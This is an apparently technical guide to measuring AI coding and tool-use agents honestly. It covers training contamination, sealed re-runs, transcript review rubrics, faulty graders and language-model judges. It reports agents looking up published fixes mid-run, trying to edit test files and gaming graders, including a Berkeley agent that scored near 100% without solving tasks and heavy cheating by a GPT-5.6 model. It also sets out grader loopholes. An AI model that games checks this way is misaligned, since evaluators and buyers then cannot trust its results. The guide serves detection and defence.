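The most direct test for training contamination is to ask the model for the answer without giving it the task. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference repair and tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit matching details from another model, and could change its approach after each turn. A language-model judge rated how much the other model had revealed, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed the answer. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

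All three models probed (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced specific details of some tasks. The published examples vary in strength, and Gemini's is the most convincing. Given little more than a task identifier, it produced the bug report's details, the repaired line and the correct line number. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and it replied with a check for a missing username or password. Only the password check suggests memorization, because the username check follows from the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and several lines of code that the repair deleted. This shows that it had memorized code from the old file, but an agent working on the task would see that code anyway, so it is weaker evidence that the model had memorized the repair.

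A successful probe shows that some information about a task got into the model, but not how much this raised the score. OpenAI writes that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it published only examples as evidence, not an estimate of the effect. A failed probe proves even less, because a model may recognize a bug in the code without being able to recite the patch, or may have learned to decline requests for verbatim text.

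To measure guessing, the evaluator runs the same probe on tasks written after the model's release, which the model can't have memorized. If the judge reports strong recall on 2% of those tasks and 20% of the public ones, most of the 20% probably reflects memory.

OpenAI applied the same method to SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete patch word for word. It recommended the benchmark in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The recall result does not rule out run-time contamination, because a model that remembers nothing about a repair can still download it.

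### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have memorized a repair written after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The evaluator can compare the model's success on tasks from before and after that date. A sharp fall on the later tasks is a warning sign of contamination. Some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, keep collecting new issues for this purpose.

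However, newer tasks may also be harder, because projects grow and easy bugs get fixed early. An older model whose training ended before either group of tasks appeared provides a control. Suppose a new agent scores 67% on the earlier tasks and 55% on the later ones, while the older model falls from 40% to 38%. The later tasks seem to be about 2 points harder, so memory would explain about 10 points of the new agent's 12-point drop. This estimate assumes that added difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points, and it becomes unreliable when the older model fails nearly every task.

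The comparison also needs many tasks, because the two groups contain different tasks and their differences in difficulty don't cancel out. With 50 tasks in each group, five trials per task, and the between-task and within-task variances from the earlier worked example, the standard error of the difference is 7.6 points, so a 12-point gap could easily be chance. Even unlimited trials per task would only reduce the standard error to 7.0 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap at the 5% significance level requires about 160 tasks in each group.

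Dates can be misleading too. A bug report may be public for years, with a proposed solution in the comments, before anyone merges a fix. A late date also doesn't stop an agent with internet access from looking up the fix during the run, since even the fix for a task published last week is already online.

### Rewritten tasks

A rewritten task is as hard as the original but different enough that a memorized answer no longer works. Changing only the wording is a weak check, because a model that memorized the fix will still pass, even if one that memorized only the question's text may fail.

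Changing the correct answer is more effective. In the airline benchmark, the evaluator could alter the flight prices so that a different flight is the cheapest one after noon. An agent that follows the policy and searches the flights will find it, while one that repeats a memorized booking will choose the wrong flight. In a coding task, the evaluator could change the required behaviour and rewrite the tests to match.

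Comparing each rewritten task with its original cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. If memory raises success by 40 points on 30% of the tasks, as in the example above, success should drop by 12 points on the rewritten versions. With the same run-to-run noise as before, 50 pairs with five trials per version give a standard error of about 4 points, so the drop would be about three times the standard error.

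Rewriting a task can change its difficulty, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows how much a few words can matter. Of 27 tasks whose instructions Dan and colleagues repaired, every configuration tested on the old version had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. To check the repairs, they asked a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, to write a solution from the new text alone. That solution had to pass the hidden tests. The same check suits tasks rewritten to detect memorization. Another suitable check is to run both versions on a model too old to have seen the originals.

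### Privately held equivalents

Tasks that have never been public avoid both routes, since their answers are neither in the training data nor on the web. SWE-bench Pro includes a set of these tasks, built from companies' private code. Models score lower on this set, and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* presents this as evidence that models are less capable at solving novel problems.

That may be right, but commercial code could also be harder for other reasons, such as worse documentation or unusual internal tools. A lower private score is good evidence of contamination only if the private tasks match the public ones in language, size of change and type of bug, and if people find them about equally hard. The cause may not matter much to a company choosing a coding agent. Scale AI advises companies to test the agent on their own repositories, and a low score there counts against the agent whatever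 the cause.

Private tasks may not stay private, because every trial sends the task to whoever runs the model. Anthropic's listed training sources include data from users who have opted in, so an evaluator should check the data settings before the first trial. Outsiders can't inspect a private task for errors, so they have to trust the people who hold it.

### The same tasks with the answers out of reach

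Evaluators can test for run-time contamination more directly by blocking the agent's access to the answers, running the same tasks again, and comparing the scores.

Jain replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, this cost Composer 2.5 almost 21 points (74.7% before, 54.0% after) and Opus 4.8 about 14 (87.1% before, 73.0% after), while Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain works for Cursor, which promotes its own benchmark built from non-public code and so has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. However, the largest drop in the study was for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

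A leak can change how agents rank, because their scores drop by different amounts when the answers are removed from reach. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and GPT-5.5, at its highest tested effort, scored 77.8%. When the agents could not reach the answers, Composer 2.5 fell behind, with 71.6% to GPT-5.5's 74.4%.

The drop in score is usually much smaller than the number of answers looked up. Opus 4.8 retrieved the repair in 63% of its passes, or about 55% of all tasks. If the auditor was right and the agent could have solved none of those tasks alone, its score would have fallen to 32%, yet it scored 73%. Other re-runs give a similar picture:

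| Re-run | Passes that used a found answer | Still passed with the answer blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 351 | 237 (68%) |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 11 | 5 (45%) |

Treating every lookup as a failure tends to understate the agent's ability. Anthropic did this for the single-agent version of Opus 4.6, marking three newly found cases as wrong instead of rerunning them. The choice hardly matters when it affects three of 1,266 questions, but it matters a great deal when it affects 351 of 731 tasks.

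Some passes turn into failures because agents vary from run to run, rather than because the answer is missing. Counting the failures that become passes helps to separate the two causes. If blocking had no effect, roughly as many failures would become passes as passes became failures. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro in which 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, an imbalance that chance can't plausibly explain.

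Losing legitimate tools might. A programmer fixing a real bug reads documentation, installs packages and looks through old commits to see why the code is the way it is. Cutting all of that off can lower the score of an agent that never looked for the answer. Evaluators have chosen different compromises:

- Superconductor, a software vendor, removes later commits but keeps everything before the starting point, so the agent can still study the project's past.
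- The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the original history in another folder and blocking five GitHub addresses. The Center warns that the fixes may be incomplete. Mirrors and package archives, for instance, are not on the list.
- Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model itself while the agent works. They also edited some instructions to tell the agent that there is no network.

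Jain's exception for package sites keeps a useful tool but may let agents look up the fix. In CAISI's transcripts, o3 sometimes used a package manager to install the latest version of a library and then read the repaired source code. It is safer to install every dependency beforehand or to provide a copy of the package site frozen at the date of the task.

Evaluators can use private tasks to estimate how much an agent's score falls because sealing the environment removes useful tools. Suppose sealing lowers the score by 14 points on public tasks and by 4 points on similar private tasks, which have no answers online. About 10 points of the drop on public tasks then come from the agent no longer being able to look up answers.

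Closing the network does not stop a model from recalling solutions it saw in training. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 revised tasks with the network closed, so it did not look up the solutions online during the run. But the repairs were public before the model existed, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent memorization.

### Reviewing the transcripts

Sealing measures how much lookups affect the score. To see how the lookups happened, evaluators can read the transcripts, which also works for benchmarks like BrowseComp, where the agent needs the web. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, Anthropic blocked a list of known sites when the model had web access, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript for signs that the model had found the answers anyway. People reviewed the flagged transcripts and scored the answers in confirmed cases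 as wrong.

Transcript review rarely detects training contamination, because recalling an answer leaves no tool call behind. The remark about `edit_only` was a lucky exception.

Evaluators should first decide what the review is for, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the purpose sets the burden of proof. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main worry is missing one. Evaluators who want to estimate how much lookups inflate a score need to know how often lookups occur, so false alarms matter as well as missed cases.

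Next comes a rubric, a written set of rules for labelling each transcript. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists suspicious behaviours in coding tasks together with the evidence each one leaves, which makes a good starting point. A usable rubric separates looking for an answer from using one:

| Label | Rule | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent works from the material the task allows | Reads the code, runs the tests |
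| Searched | It looks for this task's solution and finds nothing useful | Searches the web for the exact title of the bug report |
| Exposed | It opens material that reveals part of the solution | Reads a later commit that changes related tests |
| Used | Its answer copies or closely follows what it found | Applies a downloaded patch, submits a flag from a walkthrough |

In CAISI's transcripts, Claude Opus 4 searched a repository's history for a number connected with the bug. It found a later commit that changed the relevant tests, but it did not find the fix. This case shows why the third label is needed, since "used" would overstate what happened and "none" would be wrong.

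A keyword search takes less effort than applying a rubric. The MiMo team counted commands such as `git log --all`, which lists commits from every branch. This kind of search is useful for spotting a change during training, but it flags harmless uses of git and misses an agent that copies a file from a build folder.

Two people should then independently label the same sample of perhaps 100 transcripts, without knowing which trials passed. Where they disagree, the rule is probably unclear and needs rewriting. The rubric is worth giving to a language model only after this step. As in Jain's audit, the model should not see the outcomes either. The evaluator should test the model on human-labelled transcripts that nobody used to write the rubric or adjust the prompt.

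Checking only the transcripts that the model flags is a common shortcut, and it hides the missed cases. Suppose the model reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 120 for using a found answer. People confirm 108 of them. They also read a random 100 of the 880 unflagged transcripts and find three more, which suggests about 26 missed cases in total. The estimated rate is then

$$\frac{108 + 26}{1000} = 13.4\%$$

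An estimate based on three cases in 100 is rough, and the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 11% to 18%. Missed cases are a problem in practice. Anthropic revised its scores on both BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam after it improved its detection and found cases its original method had missed.

The last step is to compare passed and failed trials. If the agent used a found answer in 18% of the passes and only 4% of the failures, lookups probably helped. If the rates are the same, the agent may be searching routinely without gaining much. A higher rate among failures suggests that it searches when it is stuck. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, so the comparison should count trials where the agent searched for an answer separately from trials where it used one.

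Differences between tasks can distort this comparison, since well-known bugs may be both easier to fix and easier to find online. Comparing repeated trials of the same task helps. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, looks up the answer in four trials and passes all four, but passes only two of the other six. Task difficulty can't explain the gap, because the task was the same each time. Ten trials are too few to be conclusive, but the same pattern across 50 tasks would be persuasive.

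### When looking things up is part of the job

Programmers routinely search the web, and a good one who finds an existing fix will use it. One could object that an agent that does the same is showing a real skill, and that sealing the environment tests something nobody wants.

The objection is right whenever the answer would exist in the target setting. If a company runs an old version of an open-source library and wants an agent to deal with bugs that the maintainers have since repaired, the agent should find the official repair, because writing a new one would waste time. Similarly, an attacker facing a system with a well-known weakness would read the published walkthrough. But the walkthrough would not contain a real target's secrets, so an agent that copies the flag from it skips a step that the attacker would have to carry out.

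An agent that passes the test by downloading a repair has demonstrated a skill that won't help with a new bug in a company's own code, because no repair exists yet. Jain makes a similar distinction and doesn't recommend removing the internet or the history from every evaluation, since some are meant to test how well an agent uses the material available to it.

Many jobs are a mixture, and the evaluator can estimate the result from two scores. Let $s$ be the share of real tasks for which a public answer exists. Then

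$$\text{expected success} = s \times \text{open score} + (1-s) \times \text{sealed score}$$

If one bug in ten has a public answer, the SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.8 give an estimate of 0.1 × 87.1 + 0.9 × 73.0, or about 74%. This estimate assumes that the real bugs resemble the benchmark's, that the sealed agent has the tools it would have at work, and that it isn't remembering the repairs. The share $s$ belongs on the page that describes the target setting. The company can estimate it by checking how many of 50 recent bugs already had a published repair when someone started work on them.

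## Testing the programs that grade runs

Even if an agent has never seen the tasks and can't look up the answers, its score will be wrong if the grader gives wrong verdicts. A false pass is a failed trial graded as a success, and a false fail is a successful trial graded as a failure. Most agent benchmarks grade with a program, which costs little to run and normally returns the same verdict for the same result. Suppose such a program rejects every correct answer on five tasks out of fifty. An agent that does all fifty tasks correctly every time will score 90%, and running 25 trials per task will make that score look precise without correcting the error.

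### How unit tests, database comparisons and text matches go wrong

Coding benchmarks mostly use unit tests, which run a small part of a program and compare the result with the expected one. In SWE-bench, some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass from the start and should keep passing, which checks whether the patch has broken anything else. The agent passes the task only if its patch passes every test.

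The tests come from the original repair, so they may depend on its details. In an OpenAI example from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions this function, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original repair fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

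False passes occur when tests use too few inputs. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors, and the tests compare the code's output with a reference program's output on random numbers. The tests varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

The airline benchmark compares the final database with the one that would result from the reference solution, which is the list of actions that the task's author considers correct. This comparison can produce a false fail when more than one result is acceptable. If Jackson had two gift cards and never said which to use, the grader would accept only the author's choice. False passes are likely when the correct result is easy to reach by accident. When the policy forbids a request, the correct result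 is usually an unchanged database, which an agent can get by doing nothing.

A text match searches the agent's messages for a required string, such as a price. A simple match for "327" would fail an agent that wrote the amount in words and pass one that wrote "the fare is not $327". Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders accept equivalent wording and recognize negation, and that required answers be hard to guess.

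### A grader that compared the answer with itself

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced a large error to the way a harness used τ-bench's grading function. The function works in four steps:

1. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the database that the agent left.
2. It resets the database to its starting state.
3. It carries out the reference solution and computes a hash of the result.
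4. It compares the two hashes and returns a verdict.

That verdict is correct, but the function leaves the reference solution in the database instead of restoring the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it uses the verdict and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's harness scored each trial separately after the conversation had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself and recorded a match. Chen demonstrates the fault with an agent that changes nothing and says goodbye. The harness marks that agent's database as correct.

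Chen had collected 4,320 trials of τ-bench's retail tasks for an experiment on the simulated customer's language. The trials covered 30 tasks, four agents, six customer simulators and two languages, with three repetitions of every combination. Running them again would have produced different conversations, because the provider offered no way to fix the randomness or the model version. Chen instead replayed each trial's recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the result with the reference.

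Two checks support the replay. All 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones character for character, and the 137 trials that had stopped at the step limit without going through the faulty path all received the same verdicts as before.

Under the corrected grading, the number of trials with a correct database fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires passing a text match, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction turned 1,244 passes into failures and no failures into passes. The harness had originally passed 83% of the trials that failed after the correction.

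| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

Correcting the scores moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third. Its recorded lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was only 0.3 points, too small to establish it as the leader. The corrected scores don't establish a single winner either, because Qwen3.7-Plus leads Qwen3.8-Max by 1.2 points with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 6.0. Qwen3.7-Plus now leads DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8.8 points and Qwen3.8-Max leads it by 7.6. Both intervals exclude zero, although the second only just does.

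The three repetitions did not reveal the fault. The total variance of the pass/fail results, $\mu(1-\mu)$, is 0.054 at the recorded average and 0.226 at the corrected one. The fault hid about three quarters of the variance, so an evaluator looking at the spread of results would have thought these agents unusually dependable.

The exact sizes of the drops apply only to the 30 tasks and the one provider's models that were tested. The drops varied widely across those tasks, with a median of 19 points and nine above 40, so subtracting a flat 29 points from every score would not have corrected the comparison.

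### Half of the airline tasks had faults

Kirgis and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction in τ-bench's airline tasks. They examined trials of 13 models and judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine tasks, the reference solution conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation. In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and one set didn't specify which reservation to cancel. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a data type mismatch that made the grader reject correct actions.

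The models' average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained. Each group makes up half of the benchmark, so the average $x$ on the faulty tasks follows from

$$\frac{40.0 + x}{2} = 20.8, \qquad x = 1.6$$

Agents almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row, so removing those tasks nearly doubled the average score.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half. The 40.0% is the better figure for the remaining tasks, but nobody knows how agents would do on the other 25 if those tasks were repaired. The search could also have raised the average a little, because it started from tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time. If reviewers mistook a few hard but sound tasks for faulty ones, removing them would raise the score.

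A search that starts from rarely solved tasks is also likely to miss false passes. The rubric that Kirgis and colleagues wrote for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with a rule to stop if the grader had passed the trial. People then checked the results by hand, but neither the starting point nor the rubric directed them to tasks that agents passed too easily. Such tasks exist, since the do-nothing agent mentioned earlier passes 19 of the same 50. Anyone who adopts the remaining 25 tasks should run a do-nothing agent on them first.

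The number of faulty tasks also depends on who reviews them. Reviewers at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and they agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50, compared with about 25 expected by chance. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, more than either group of people. Each model found over 90% of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had judged faulty, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's were on tasks that they had judged sound. Language models are therefore a good first filter here, provided that people make the final decision.

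### One checklist, ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from earlier research, their own experience of building benchmarks, and known faults in 17 widely used benchmarks. Its three parts cover whether an agent needs the intended ability to pass a task, whether a pass means real success, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. The items on grading differ by type of grader. Those for unit tests include having people verify the tests and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. For database comparisons, the grader should accept every correct final state and check parts of the database that the agent had no reason to touch.

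They applied the checklist to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten fell short in reporting. They then ran experiments to measure how much the faults mattered.

The do-nothing agent's 38% score comes from this work and is the share of airline tasks in which the agent should refuse the request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower, at 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks call for a refusal, so the same weakness affects retail scores far less.

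A grader can also become inaccurate over time. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer use, and some of its graders look for particular elements on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues checked, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. This lowered the leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist while revising CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. One of the benchmark's grading rules had counted attacks as successful on too little evidence, which raised scores by 32.5 points.

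The seven-in-ten figure is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general, because the benchmarks were chosen for their popularity. The checklist gives one point for each item satisfied, so a benchmark can lose as much for a missing baseline as for a grader that passes empty answers. The measured effects are therefore more useful than the checklist totals.

### Which tasks OpenAI's reviewers examined

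OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks, concentrating in both on tasks that already looked suspicious. In SWE-bench Verified, its reviewers examined the 138 of 500 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix, in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and seven had other faults.

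Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share of faulty tasks is probably higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and tasks with tests that accept wrong patches would mostly be in that group. If no agent could legitimately pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit.

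OpenAI had already checked for faults of this kind when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts independently examined each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removed the faulty ones.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI checked the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro for broken ones. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its original code and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's published estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

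The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI agents' review. False passes seem harder to recognize than false fails, perhaps because a reviewer has to think of an input that the tests don't cover.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. Reviewing a random sample of them would give an estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed. If five tasks in a sample of 100 turned out to be broken, that would suggest about 22 of the 445 are broken.

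The leading score on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%, which is higher than it should be if the audit is right. With 27.4% of tasks broken, an agent that passed every sound task would score 72.6%. If it also passed every task with over-lenient tests, it would score 76.7%, or 75.3% on the engineers' figures. The leading agent must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. It could have done so by guessing what the tests checked for, remembering the fix or looking it up.

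Faulty tests don't always change how agents rank. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, corrected the errors in SWE-bench Verified's tests and compared the order of the top ten agents before and after. The corrections reordered neighbouring agents no more than randomly deleting a sixth of each agent's passes would have. The gaps between neighbours were smaller than the errors in the tests, so their order was already unreliable. In Chen's data, however, the error was almost ten points larger for some agents than for others, which was enough to change the leading group.

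### Seven checks, in order

The evaluator should run every check through the complete harness that will grade the real trials. Someone who looked only at the scores from τ-bench's own runner would not have found the error in Chen's labels.

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. It should fail every task that requires an action, and its score on the whole benchmark is the baseline for all other scores. Chen also used an agent that states the required facts without making the required changes, to test whether the text match alone can produce a pass. When the agent should refuse a request, an unchanged database is not enough evidence for a pass, so the grader could also require that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer which rule applies.

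Next, the evaluator runs the grader on each task's reference solution, which should pass. A failure points to a bug in the grader or a change in the environment, like the website changes that broke OSWorld's tasks, so it makes sense to repeat this check before each new round of testing. The check can't detect a wrong reference solution. For example, a cancellation that violates the airline's policy will pass if the task's author put it in the answer key, and someone has to read the policy to find the mistake.

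An evaluator can use valid alternative solutions to test whether the grader accepts correct work that differs from the author's. For coding tasks, a second engineer can write a solution from the instructions alone, as in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. For the airline, the evaluator could write the same price in several formats or make the same changes in a different order. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed trials and found eight OSWorld solutions that reached the goal by a valid route but failed the grader's check. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. The analysis found that overly narrow tolerances on numerical answers understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

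The evaluator then scores the same finished trial twice and compares both the verdicts and the state of the database before and after. The fault that Chen describes shows up at the second scoring, and the check needs no language model or human judgment. The evaluator can also score a batch of trials in a different order to expose graders that carry something over from one trial to the next. Chen recommends rerunning tests like these automatically whenever the harness changes.

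Replay rebuilds the final state from the recorded tool calls. If the replayed trial gets a different verdict, either the original grading or the replay is wrong, and comparing the tool responses helps to show which. Replay also saves money after a repair, since the evaluator can correct thousands of old verdicts without running the agents again. It works only if the harness records every call in a form that another program can execute, and if the environment can return to a known starting state. Chen tried to apply the same methods to a second, independently built benchmark but could not, because its records didn't let an outside program reconstruct the correct final state.

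To test the checks themselves, an evaluator can deliberately break the grader, for instance by making it pass everything, and see whether any check raises an alarm. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of a grader and tried each in τ-bench's retail domain, its airline domain and an artificial one. The fault measurably changed behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations, and Chen's eight checks detected 54 of those 57. The three misses all came from one version, a grader that concealed its own errors. In 15 of the combinations, the only check to raise an alarm was the test that uses agents that do nothing and agents that only talk. The checks raised no alarm on the repaired grader. Chen invented all the faults, so this detection rate doesn't predict how often the checks would catch an unknown one.

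None of these tests can establish that the author's idea of success is sensible, so people also have to review a random sample of real trials. They should see passes and fails without knowing which is which, and decide from the task and the policy whether the agent succeeded. Suppose an evaluator has run 200 tasks five times each and the grader has passed 600 of the 1,000 trials. Reviewers read 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails, and conclude that the grader was wrong about eight of the passes and 15 of the fails. The corrected success rate is

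$$0.60 \times 0.92 + 0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.612$$

Correcting the grader's errors barely changes the score of 60%, although the grader was wrong in almost 11% of trials, because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel. They may not cancel for another agent, or for one kind of task. Reviewing only the fails would have raised the score to 66%, and reviewing only the passes would have lowered it to 55%. Selecting tasks that o3 had trouble with, as OpenAI did, has the same weakness as reviewing only the fails.

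The corrected figure in this example has a standard error of about 2 points if the reviewed trials come from different tasks. Reading five trials of one task provides less information than reading one trial from each of five tasks, because the grader probably made the same mistake in all five trials of the same task. A sample of this size also provides little information about rare errors. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, and the transcript searches in the previous section are better suited to finding it.

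Reviewers can only judge what the harness has saved. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, removing the screenshots changed 12 verdicts by one AI reviewer and 13 by another, and roughly halved the number of false fails that either detected. When the evidence for some trials is missing, the evaluator can report a range instead of guessing. According to Chen, Gao and Zhou (2026) sort records into those whose evidence supports a pass, those whose evidence supports a fail, and those whose evidence is insufficient. With $P$ supported passes and $U$ unknowns among $N$ records, the success rate lies in the range

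$$\left[\frac{P}{N},\; \frac{P+U}{N}\right]$$

If 60 of 100 records support a pass and eight are unclear, the pass rate for those 100 is between 60% and 68%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range won't narrow with more trials if the harness keeps failing to save the same evidence.

A grader can be wrong even when the range is narrow. Gao and Zhou examined 300 records of retail tasks from a later version of τ-bench. Only one record lacked evidence of the final state, and that gap could widen the range by a third of a percentage point. But in 24 records (8%), the grader's verdict disagreed with the recorded actions.

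### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

The grader errors described so far were accidents. An agent can also produce a result that meets the grader's conditions without doing what the task asked, which CAISI calls grader gaming. The term covers both deliberate shortcuts and lucky discoveries, which are often hard to tell apart from the outside.

CAISI found few cases in its older transcripts where a model passed by using a loophole. Of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five with code that CAISI judged would not properly fix the bug. CAISI found no such cases for the other four models. On a private 15-task version of CVE-Bench, several models passed without exploiting the vulnerability the task targeted. Different models tended to find loopholes in the same tasks, so a loophole can raise every score on a leaderboard, and agreement between models doesn't show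 that the grader works.

An agent built to exploit graders can inflate scores much further. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that Berkeley researchers wrote one that scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. These results show how vulnerable the graders are to deliberate attack. They don't show that published scores on those benchmarks were obtained this way, which an evaluator can only check by reading the transcripts.

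Isolating the grader from the agent prevents part of the problem. The agent should not be able to reach the grader or its files, and the harness should restore them from a clean copy before scoring. CAISI's harness did this for the test files in SWE-bench Verified, and none of the models' attempts to alter them succeeded.

Once reviewers have found runs that passed the grader without completing the task, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 trials include 60 real successes, 10 of these false passes, and 30 failures. The success rate is 60% if the false passes count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 67% if the evaluator drops them.

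The choice can matter much more than that. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its three estimates, as R&D World reports them, were:

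| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Dropped from the data | about 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the human times for METR's tasks range from a few minutes to a day. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours therefore extrapolates well beyond the longest tasks, and changing a few verdicts on those tasks can change the estimate substantially.

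METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether the agent will do a job as instructed, but it may understate what the model could do if the shortcut were unavailable. Counting the attempts as successes measures the ability to satisfy the grader, which is of little use to anyone who needs the work done. Excluding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which were among the most informative.

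METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. More runs with the same graders would narrow the intervals but would not show which way of counting is right. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, as evaluators did when they blocked access to published answers.

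## Testing language-model judges

No program can decide whether a set of slides is ready for a client, or whether an agent explained clearly why a ticket was not refundable. Evaluators leave such questions to people or, because people are slow and expensive, to a language model acting as a judge. A judge's error rate can differ between agents, so its errors are harder to correct than a fixed fault in a program.

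### What the judge works from

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to judge other agents' work on 100 investment-banking tasks, which involve producing spreadsheets, slides and reports. Bankers wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 150 pass/fail criteria, each weighted by importance. The judge opens the files and runs code. A judge that read only a text version of a spreadsheet couldn't tell a working formula from a typed-in number.

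A judge can also compare the work with a reference answer. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, built coding benchmarks from changes that engineers at Meta had already merged. Their judge scores the agent's patch from 0 to 100 against the merged one, and a patch passes above a set threshold. To see how much the reference mattered, they graded the same patches from four models again with less information, on about 50 tasks:

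| What the judge saw | Pass rates of the four models |
|---|---|
| The agent's patch and the merged patch | 64% to 73% |
| The agent's patch and the task description | 90% to 100% |
| Only the agent's account of its work | 90% to 96% |

The stronger models still had higher average scores in all three cases, so an evaluator who checked only whether the ranking was sensible would have missed that the second and third judges passed almost everything.

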